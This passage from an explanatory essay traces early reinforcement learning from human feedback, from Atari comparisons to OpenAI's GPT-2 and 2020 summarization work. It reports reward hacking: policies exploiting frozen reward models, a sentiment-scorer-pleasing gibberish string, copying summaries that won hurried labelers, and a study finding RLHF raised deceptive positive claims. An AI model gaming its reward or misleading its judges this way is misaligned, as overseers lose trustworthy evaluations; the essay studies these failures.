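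The test supports part of DeepMind's claim that a person can spot and correct undesired behavior, since later comparisons could have corrected the rallying. But the claim is too strong in saying "any undesired behaviours", because labelers saw so little of the play. An Atari run contains about two million clip-lengths of play, and people saw 11,000 clips. If a policy does something dangerous once in every 100,000 clip-lengths, it will do so about 20 times during training, but a random sample of 11,000 clips has only about a 10% chance of including an example. Choosing clips on which the reward models' predictions differ could improve those odds, but only if the predictions differ on the dangerous behavior.

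Labelers also had few ways to respond. If both clips showed the same bad habit, labelers could not record an objection to it by choosing a clip or marking a tie, and the software discarded any pair they declined to compare.

### Adding demonstrations

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried to reduce the labor further. They thought comparisons alone were not enough, because a policy that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and an hour of a person's comparisons provides only a few hundred bits of information. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) They therefore trained the policy first to imitate recordings of an experienced game tester, then improved it through comparisons.

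They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 labels, about nine hours' work at the rate they assumed. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore a long way before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games, and on Pong and Enduro the policy outplayed the tester. But on Private Eye, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the team also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred play.

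The study also confirmed the lesson from Pong with a stricter test. The researchers took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. This did not help significantly on any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies exploited flaws in the frozen model, and the reward it gave them kept rising while their true score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind, and concluded that online human feedback was effective in preventing reward hacking on Atari games.

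That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, most of the study's experiments used simulated answers, which arrived after every 100,000 steps. Second, even the "online" feedback from real people came in small batches, about six hours apart. Between batches, the policy took some 1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of play.

People also introduced errors of their own. In Pong and Breakout, the human labeler favored hitting the ball over scoring points, and the policy sometimes learned to drop the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler punished deaths, which the game's own score doesn't, and the policy became passive. The paper classed these as mismatches between the person's reward and the game's, not as reward hacking. More feedback from the same person would not have helped, since that person's choices were the cause. Human labels did better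 than simulated ones on only one of the nine games.

Researchers elsewhere still found the approach too demanding. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) proposed learning a reward from imperfect demonstrations instead, and objected that the 2017 method needed thousands of labels and "constant human supervision". The labeling took five hours spread over a day of training, so "constant" is an exaggeration. But someone did have to be available while the policy trained, which became a burden when OpenAI applied the method to language.

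### Online collection meets language

Ziegler and colleagues initially believed that online collection would be crucial for language models. In their online setup, labelers kept judging new text from the policy as it trained, and the software retrained the reward model 19 times. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up. The team also trained policies offline, using a reward model trained only on judgments of text from the original GPT-2. Labelers then compared text from the two kinds of policy.

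| Task | Labels used | How often labelers preferred the online version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% (71% in the introduction) |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Online collection made no difference on the simple style tasks but helped with summaries. For the Reddit posts, the paper gives 71% in its introduction and 64% in its table of results, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is safer to quote because the table describes how the team obtained it, with three labelers voting on each of 1,024 posts. OpenAI's post omits the numbers and reports that the offline strategy "performed poorly".

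The evidence is weaker than that wording implies. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the team could rarely afford to repeat a run with human labelers. A Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that the online version's advantage on an automatic measure of word overlap might be largely noise.

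Gathering labels, training the reward model and training the policy all happened at the same time, so a bug in one part broke the whole system, and the researchers struggled to test any part alone. Labels had to come back quickly, typically within about 30 minutes according to OpenAI, which left little time to check them. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels.

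One of the safeguards also weakened during training. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, mixed in test questions that had agreed answers and used text from the original GPT-2. At first nobody could tell these from the real questions, but that changed as the policy's writing changed. When the researchers later checked a sample, they agreed with the labelers on about 40% of questions and with each other on about 60%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The weak checks help explain why the team failed to notice that labelers were rewarding copied summaries.

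For their next project, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches, with people judging each new policy's output only between training runs. They called this the right middle ground between online and offline collection, though their experiments had not tested slower, more careful batches. The offline runs had used only one round of labels, collected through the same rushed process because the team had set everything up for online work.

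### The reversed reward

During the same project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy received more reward for text that people liked less. The reward included a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's text moves away from what the original model would write. Reversing the whole reward turns that penalty into a bonus for strange text, which would normally produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals apparently canceled out. The policy kept writing fluent English while it was trained to produce the opposite of what labelers wanted.

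The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the policy soon wrote only such text, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Better judgments would not have prevented this. The reward model may have learned the labelers' preferences well, but that would only have helped the policy violate them more precisely. The labelers also had no way to object, since they could only submit which of four texts was best. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested a mechanism like the "Andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which workers can pull to halt the production line. It would have let any labeler stop a training run that was going wrong.

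In 2017 and 2018, people overseeing training could influence it only through the reward model, so they could not correct a fault in how the software used the reward. The proposed stop cord would give them a separate control, but it would work only if labelers saw output from the current run. They see it under online collection, but under batched collection they see nothing until the run is over.

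### What survived the move to batches

Stiennon and colleagues carried out the plan in their 2020 summarization project, retraining their models after each round of collection on all the data gathered so far. They called this the "offline setting", although in the 2019 paper "offline" had meant a single round of labels on the original model.

| Project | When people judged the policy's output | Most human labels used for one policy |
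|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | During training, at an uneven pace | 5,500 |
| Atari games with demonstrations, 2018 | About every six hours during training | 6,800 |
| Summaries, 2019 (online version) | During training, with answers in about 30 minutes | 60,000 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Between training runs | About 65,000 |

The 2020 team still applied the lesson from Pong, but more slowly. They trained four successive generations of reward models, and people judged output from newly trained policies along the way. About 23% of the final set of comparisons included at least one summary from a policy trained with RL, according to the paper's list of training data. In the last round of collection, the share was about two thirds. So the labels were not static in the sense that Christiano and colleagues had warned against, although Stiennon and colleagues admitted that they had no systematic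 plan for which policies to sample.

People could no longer correct a policy during a training run. The final policies were trained against a frozen reward model, and no one's judgments of those policies fed back into it. If a policy had found a new loophole, people could have caught it in the later evaluation but could not have steered training away from it. The team's tests showed that this danger was real. When they optimized policies harder against an earlier reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until a higher predicted reward went with lower human preference.

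The 2020 team relied on the KL penalty, one of whose stated purposes was to stop the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model had seen in training. In 2017, people were supposed to judge new behavior as it appeared, whereas the 2020 penalty automatically discouraged the policy from straying far into new behavior between rounds of judgment. The penalty is cheaper than human judgment and runs continuously, but it limits good departures from the starting model as well as bad ones, and someone has to choose its strength.

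Collecting labels in batches gave the researchers time to check them. In 2020 labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another, but the team had also changed how it trained and supervised labelers, so this agreement can't be credited to batching alone. The trade-off was sensible for summaries of Reddit posts, because a bad summary during training hurts nobody, while a careless judgment can spoil the reward model. It would make less sense for a system that can do damage while it trains.

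Affordability declined more with summarization. Stiennon and colleagues listed time and cost among the limitations of their work, since the training data alone required thousands of hours of labeling. They trained each main policy on a million summaries, and their comparisons contained about 130,000 summaries, or 13% of that number. The equivalent figure for Atari was 0.55%. Using the same labels for several policies spread the cost, but the saving from the reward model still fell from a factor of hundreds to less than ten. The cost in 2017 was low partly because a labeler could watch two game clips and choose between them in five seconds.

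## Moving from games to language

Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI told Wiblin and Harris in *PhD or programming?* (2018) that the backflip and the other early experiments were "toy tasks". He said the team didn't care about making robots do backflips, and that natural language was a step towards problems it did care about. About four people were working on that step, while most projects on OpenAI's safety team had one or two. Ziegler admitted that they had nothing groundbreaking yet, but he wanted to start early to leave more time to make their alignment ideas work with language. Ten months later, OpenAI published its first results from applying the method to text, with Ziegler as lead author.

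### Why language

Ziegler and colleagues expected that people would need words to give AI systems complex goals in the real world. They called natural language "a rich medium for expressing value-laden concepts". Choices between clips of Pong can't teach a system about rudeness, unfairness or dishonesty, because the game gives players no opportunity for them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell published seven months before the GPT-2 paper, adds that values are hard to separate from facts. A system that learns to make good statements may have to learn both that rain is good for plants and that many people dislike it. Much later, in a recorded conversation, one of Anthropic's co-founders gave a similar reason for the group's early excitement about language models, saying that the models would have to understand implicit knowledge.

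Another reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for working on language was that a system could use it to explain its work. In 2017, a person chose between clips of a robot moving, and the robot gave no explanation. On a harder task, the person may miss something important, and an explanation could help them judge the work more accurately.

Third, Irving and Askell had warned that safety research was often limited to games and simple robotics, while problems on the human side might appear only when people discuss values in ordinary language. They expected quick answers to direct questions to reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgment. In its post, OpenAI wrote that conversation between people and machines would be essential for finding out what people value, so it wanted to try its safety methods on tasks that resemble conversation more than games do.

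GPT-2 made the move practical. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of web pages, so it could already write plausible paragraphs. An untrained network would have picked at random from some 50,000 tokens, and labelers would have had only nonsense to compare. The team used a version with 774 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

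### The capability case and the safety case

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that learning rewards for language was "important both from a capability and safety perspective", and argued for each separately.

The capability case for RL starts from a weakness in supervised learning, where a language model learns to predict each next word of human-written text from the correct words before it. When the model writes on its own, it continues from its own words, and one mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training, where more mistakes are likely. RL can correct these mistakes because it trains the model on its own output. But RL needs a reward, and the automatic ones for text were crude. The paper quotes a warning from Romain Paulus and co-authors, who had worked on summarization, that maximizing a single measure of word overlap "can be detrimental to the model quality". Ziegler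 and colleagues reasoned that because language models already learn from human data in supervised learning, RL for language would need human data too. They thought this especially relevant to dialogue, whose goal is hard to define without the person taking part in it.

The safety case starts from proposals for supervising more advanced AI, such as debate and amplification, which need people and models to exchange questions and answers. Games couldn't show whether people can train a model to do that. Ziegler and colleagues conceded that language models were unlikely to be ready for the full versions of these tasks, but cited an experiment by Ethan Perez and co-authors in which debaters that quoted from a text already improved question answering. Ziegler and colleagues described their own work as a step in that direction. The OpenAI post adds an argument missing from the paper, that training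 with a learned reward can take account of "important criteria like 'don't lie'". A labeler can prefer a true sentence to a false one even though nobody knows how to write honesty as a formula.

The team could test much of the capability case immediately by asking people which text they preferred. Most of the safety case depended on methods that nobody had yet made work at scale. The exception was "don't lie", because the team instructed people to consider accuracy when judging summaries.

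### Choosing among four samples

The researchers gave GPT-2 four tasks. Two were to continue a short excerpt from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

For each excerpt or article, a labeler read four samples and picked the best. The 2017 project had used pairs, but reading an article takes much longer than watching a two-second clip, and four options spread that effort over more text. The formula for pairs extends naturally. If the reward model gives the four samples scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted chance that the labeler picks sample $b$ is

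$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

If one sample scores 1 and the others 0, the chance of picking it is $e/(e+3)$, or about 48%, compared with 25% for a random guess. Training again raises the probability that the model gives to the choices people made. (The paper prints this loss without its minus sign, which would train the model to do the opposite.)

An earlier version of the experiment asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Ratings carry more information in principle, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing samples. Ratings also tended to bunch around a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

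The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, because judging text requires understanding it. The team gave the copy a new final layer that outputs a single number for the whole text, whereas the 2017 reward model scored each moment of a clip. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that text from the original GPT-2 had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A text that scores 1.5 is therefore one and a half standard deviations better than GPT-2's average output, by the reward model's estimate.

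They also tried using one network as both reward model and policy, hoping that shared training would leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but this never worked. The policy trained on two million samples and the reward model on at most 60,000 choices, so a shared network couldn't stay good at judging without overfitting, which means memorizing the few choices it had.

### The reward minus a penalty

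The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. For each text it wrote, its reward was

$$\text{reward} = r - \beta \ln\left(\pi / \rho\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the text, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy writes it in response to the given input, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would. The logarithm is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as the policy becomes more likely than the original model to write the text. Its average over the policy's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

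Suppose a summary scores 1.5 and the logarithm is 20. For Reddit posts the team set $\beta$ to 0.03, so the penalty is 0.6 and the policy receives a reward of 0.9. For news articles it set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the penalty is 2 and the reward is −0.5. This is below the 0 that GPT-2's ordinary text would get on average, so the summary's higher score doesn't make up for the larger penalty. The table gives the reward for other distances.

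| Log-probability ratio | Reward with $\beta$ = 0.03 | Reward with $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 50 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

A logarithm of 20 means that the policy is about 485 million times as likely as GPT-2 to write that exact summary. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so a 75-token summary can reach it with an average increase of only about 30% in the probability of each token.

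With this reward, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}} \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score. If two summaries are equally likely under GPT-2 and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 28 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.03. Text that the original model would never write still has zero probability, however high its score. In a test with a smaller GPT-2, the trained policy was still well short of this ideal after two million samples, though longer training mostly closed the gap.

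The idea of penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting model came from *Sequence Tutor* (2016), in which Natasha Jaques and co-authors trained a sequence model to maximize a reward while staying close to the original model. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to keep it near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and the team relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

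The paper includes an example of training without the penalty. The researchers replaced the labelers with a program, based on Amazon reviews, that scored how positive a text was. The policy answered several excerpts with the same string, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the program rated such output 99.97% positive. Rewarding variety directly only led the policy to write more varied gibberish. The example shows why the team didn't want to maximize a learned score by itself, though it doesn't show how quickly a reward model based on people's choices would fail, because the judge was a program.

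The formula outlasted the project, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large-scale training works without the penalty, and that it limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't repair the reward. GPT-2's summaries were an earlier example of this limitation.

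### Style tasks

On the style tasks, labelers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The test covered 1,024 excerpts for each task. Models tuned on 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons did about the same.

In the more telling comparison, labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time over one trained on scores from the program that rated Amazon reviews. This supports the capability case, because the program's scores were the sort of automatic reward a researcher might otherwise have used. The program was a fairly weak alternative, though, because it had learned to detect happiness from product reviews and was used to score fiction.

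The samples suggest that the policy had learned a narrow idea of happiness. The paper prints three continuations for each of three excerpts. In one excerpt, a group walks up to the counter at a police station, and in another, someone called Gunnar is in a tense scene. All six of the tuned model's continuations for these two excerpts contain a smile, while none of the untuned model's do. Six samples prove little, but smiling characters are easy for a hurried labeler to reward.

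### Summaries that copied

The summarization policies, trained on 60,000 comparisons, became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which mostly reproduced whole sentences from the source. They chose where to copy from and rarely began with phrases such as "hi" or "okay, so". The untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the researchers couldn't attribute this to the reward model.

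The next table gives the post's figures for copied sentences and the results of the authors' own check of 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Source of the summary | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
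| GPT-2 tuned on labelers' choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 tuned on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries first, then labelers' choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries themselves | 1% | 3% | not reported | not reported |

The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into something false. Copying a whole sentence usually leaves it true. (The paper's text gives the copiers' accuracy as 90% and 95%, but 26 and 29 out of 30 come to 87% and 97%.)

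The policy learned to copy without being programmed to. Under the labelers' instructions, a summary was bad if it included information missing from the source, but the instructions didn't mention copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, probably because GPT-2 already copied. The penalty discourages strange text, so it didn't discourage copying ordinary sentences written by journalists.

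### The labelers and the authors

Labelers chose the copying model's summaries over human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This is weak evidence that the 2019 model wrote better summaries than people did, because labelers also chose the first three sentences of the source over the human-written summary, 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. They preferred those three sentences to the trained model's summaries too, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. OpenAI opened its post by saying that it had matched the labelers' preferences, but by this measure, copying the first three sentences, which takes a few lines of code and no training, matched them slightly better.

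In the post, the researchers disagreed with the labelers' verdict on the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought that labelers were working fast and had adopted the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". In the paper, they wrote only that labelers "may" have done this. The researchers inferred the rule from the labelers' choices, and neither document reports asking the labelers how they decided.

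An appendix to the paper contains some support for the inference. On the sentiment task, a labeler agreed with an author on 44% of questions and with another labeler on 38%. On Reddit summaries the order was reversed, at 38% with an author and 46% with another labeler. If the labelers had merely been careless, their errors should have lowered agreement with one another at least as much as agreement with the authors. The reversal suggests that they shared a standard of their own for summaries. The margin of error is about five points for the author figures, so this is a hint and no more. (The main text attributes the 38% and 46% between labelers to authors and labelers, which hides the pattern.)

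The 2019 labelers weren't always wrong. One human-written Reddit summary among the 2019 paper's samples reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Stiennon and colleagues, six of whom had worked on that paper, later found that a new group of labelers also preferred a news article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. When the researchers checked by hand, they generally agreed with the labelers. On Reddit posts, though, they found that simple copying did poorly with their more carefully trained labelers. The 2019 labelers' judgment therefore looks worst on Reddit, although the later project also filtered its posts for quality, so the results are hard to compare exactly.

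Ziegler and colleagues recognized the danger in their test design, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who had supplied its training data. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They knew they would label honestly but were uneasy about presenting their own opinions as results, and the check of 30 summaries was the only set of their ratings they felt comfortable reporting.

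"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of comparing summaries. A labeler who compares summaries has to weigh a missing point against an awkward sentence or a small error, which even the researchers found hard to do consistently. Descriptions or corrections might produce more agreement, since two people who pick different faults can each accept that the other has found a real one.

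For the next project the team instead kept comparisons and worked more closely with the labelers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers with each other 73%. Each choice was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%, and the rise from 2019 is smaller than it looks. The researchers defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and said they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. So when the two groups differed, the researchers' judgment was the standard, at least for summaries of Reddit posts.

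Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether labelers always have a standard. They argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question, and that this is common for the value judgments that matter most. When they removed the least consistent labelers from existing data, the majority's view of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, better instructions can make labelers more consistent without uncovering values they already held. That would be a bigger problem for the 2019 hope of extracting information about human values than for the narrower goal of writing good summaries.

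### Did the model learn not to lie?

The paper says that the copying model "at least does not lie". The post claimed that reward learning lets training represent the criterion "don't lie", and the experiment supports this in a limited sense. The researchers wrote the rule in ordinary English, labelers applied it in their choices, and the trained policy made far fewer false statements than GPT-2 had.

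The model that started from human-written summaries is a better test because it paraphrased instead of copying. Training it on labelers' choices raised its accuracy from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, differences small enough to be chance. Labelers' choices thus improved accuracy a great deal when the policy could do so by copying, but hardly at all when it had to paraphrase. The simplest explanation is that the reward model had learned to detect copied text, which happened to be true, rather than whether a summary followed from its source.

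The argument for human feedback was that it could express goals no programmer could write down. A rule that rewards copying is easy to program, so the copying summaries do little to support this argument, but the style results support it better.

Accuracy in this test was also narrower than honesty, because a summary that copied a falsehood from a Reddit post would pass. Irving and Askell had warned that a system trained on human judgments might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best". Such a system can mislead people without intending to, by producing whatever its judges tend to accept.

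Later evidence shows that training can make this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a more recent language model, Llama-3-8b, made deceptively positive claims before and after RLHF. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative. These figures are evidence against assuming that training on human approval will favor honesty by default. They don't explain GPT-2's copying, because the model, tasks and feedback differed from those of 2019.

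## Replacing a rough metric with human judgment in summarization

OpenAI's researchers returned to summarization in 2020 with larger models and better-trained labelers. OpenAI's post said that in the short term it wanted to test whether human feedback could improve its models on useful tasks. For the longer term, it presented the project as part of its safety work, and thought that aligning models with people's goals would be very important as the models became more powerful.

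Stiennon and colleagues connected the two aims in the paper's section on broader impacts. Many applications already optimize simple metrics that only roughly match what their designers intend, and they gave the example of YouTube recommendations that promote clickbait. They thought training on human preferences might soon bring such applications closer to what is good for people. In the long term, they expected more capable systems to make mistakes that are harder to notice and do more damage. A false statement in a news summary does little harm and is easy to catch by reading the article. In driving, by contrast, they thought a system that imitates people may be much less safe than one that optimizes for what people prefer.

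Summarization could directly test the short-term aim, but it could offer only indirect support for the long-term one, by showing that the method works on a task where people can still catch the errors.

### What imitation and word overlap miss

The usual way to build a summarizer was to train a language model to predict summaries that people had written. Stiennon and colleagues objected that this training doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose a person wrote "my sister broke my phone", and the model gave "sister" and "broke" a probability of 0.1 each. Each word would add $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the training loss. But writing "smashed" instead of "broke" would barely change the meaning, while writing "brother" instead of "sister" would make the summary false.

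A model that learns to predict human text also learns to produce the bad summaries in its training data. OpenAI's post adds that such a model may make up facts when it is unsure. The people who wrote the training text usually knew the facts, but the model learns their confident style without learning the facts.

Researchers typically scored the results with ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Its measures count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a computer's summary shares with summaries people wrote. The simplest of them, ROUGE-N, looks at sequences of $N$ words:

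$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{sequences in the human summary that also appear in the computer's}}{\text{all sequences in the human summary}}$$

If the human summary is "my boss is angry because I missed a shift", the sentence "I missed a shift because my boss is angry" reverses cause and effect, but it contains all nine words and scores 100% on single words and 75% on word pairs. "Skipped work and now my manager's furious" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only the word "my", so it scores 11% on single words and 0% on pairs.

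Stiennon and colleagues cited earlier criticism that ROUGE matches human judgment poorly, then tested this claim on their own data. They took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the one a labeler preferred, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| What picks the better summary | Reddit, supervised model | Reddit, human feedback model | News, supervised model |
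|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% | 67% |
| The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 70% | 62% | 67% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 57% | 56% | 62% |
| Choosing the one the supervised model finds more probable | 54% | 47% | 48% |

ROUGE did no better than chance on summaries from the best model. Some of that drop comes from the pairs being harder, since labelers also agreed with each other less, but the reward model stayed above chance. The last row supports the complaint about imitation, because the probability that a supervised model gives to a summary is a poor predictor of whether people will like it. In the news column, however, the reward model beat the rule "choose the longer one" by only about four points.

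A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, pointed out that human feedback would be unnecessary if RL on ROUGE worked equally well. An appendix contained a version of that comparison using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ summaries and a metric picks the one to keep. The researchers tried values of $N$ up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of their reward models, and at a substantially lower level. They had tested ROUGE with selection, not with RL as the reviewer had asked, but the reviewer still raised the paper's score after their reply.

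### Collecting 64,832 comparisons

The posts came from a collection of about three million Reddit posts, each with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary by the person who wrote the post. The team kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length on quality. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers avoided training on news because copying the start of an article already does very well there.

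The method was nearly the same as in 2019, and two of the NeurIPS reviewers remarked that it contained little or nothing new. The larger changes were in scale and in the work with labelers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the summary, so they had no financial reason to rush. New labelers went through paid training in which they sometimes immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team later held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the weakest performers.

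Before seeing a post, labelers read each of two summaries alone and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared the two on a nine-point scale of confidence. The instructions listed criteria in order of importance, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one difficult example from the paper, four of seven labelers preferred a summary with an inaccuracy to an accurate one that missed the main point.

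The 77% agreement between labelers and researchers covers only summaries from one of the supervised models, where the researchers had done the most labeling. Agreement was 73% in the main evaluation, and the researchers estimated the same figure for the data that trained the reward model. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs. It also found that discarding labels from less reliable workers, or labels given with low confidence, did not help the reward model and generally hurt it.

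### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model about ten times its size 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback reached about 70%.

Some of this was length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that gives each source of summaries a quality, $q$, and includes a separate term for the ratio of the lengths, $L$:

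$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(q_A - q_B + c \ln (L_A / L_B)\right)}}$$

Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves only the difference in quality. This lowered the larger model's 70% to about 65%. The correction assumes that extra length helps every model equally. It is also debatable how much of length's effect should count as bias, since a longer summary can say more.

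On a seven-point scale, the feedback models were rated higher than the supervised models for accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors. It also copied slightly less than that supervised model, so the copying that had spoiled the 2019 results does not explain the improvement.

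This is good evidence for the short-term aim. But beating the Reddit authors is a modest standard, because they were writing a quick line for other users. OpenAI thought its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

### Transfer to news

The researchers also had the models summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* without training them on any news summaries. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

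| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Same size, no fine-tuning | 142 | 4.60 |
| Same size, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Same size, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger Google model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
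| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Feedback on Reddit summaries helped the model summarize news, while imitating Reddit users didn't help at all. This is the paper's strongest sign that labelers' choices taught the model something general about summaries. The human-written news summaries are a low standard, though. They sometimes left out a key point, probably because they were written as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

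The paper's abstract calls the model's news summaries "nearly as good" as the human ones, while OpenAI's post says they are better once length is taken into account. The paper estimates that the model's rating rises by 0.87 for every 100 extra characters. Extending that trend from 175 characters to the human average of 314 would add 1.21 and bring the rating to 6.46. The abstract's wording is safer, because the lengths of the model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters and this calculation extends the trend far beyond them.

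### The missing demonstrations

The gap between 61% and 43% does not isolate the effect of learning from comparisons. Both kinds of model learned from whatever Reddit users had written, but the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers, who followed the researchers' idea of a good summary. Perhaps any sensible use of that labor would have helped.

A fair test would pay the same people to write summaries for the same number of hours, then train a supervised model on those summaries. For example, 3,000 hours at five minutes per summary would produce 36,000 careful demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues accepted that a fair comparison needed something like this, but they called it "prohibitively expensive" and left it to future work.

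They also argued that reward modeling is more likely to scale to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. This is a reasonable case for developing the method even if demonstrations would have worked better on Reddit posts. It doesn't show whether they would have, and writing two sentences about a Reddit post doesn't take great skill or much time.

A contemporary critic also noted that the people who rated the final models had apparently supplied the training data too, a problem that had worried the 2019 team. The 2020 labelers agreed with the researchers fairly often, unlike those of 2019, but the researchers had also written the standard and trained the labelers to apply it. The experiment shows that comparisons can move a model towards a standard that the existing text doesn't meet, but not whether they do so better than demonstrations written to the same standard.

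### Preferences without reinforcement learning

The same critic argued that the project combined two almost unrelated ideas: collecting people's preferences to improve a language model, and using RL to maximize a score for a whole piece of text, where the score could come from anything. The good results did not show how much each idea contributed. It matters whether the project needed RL, because RL is expensive to run and often unstable.

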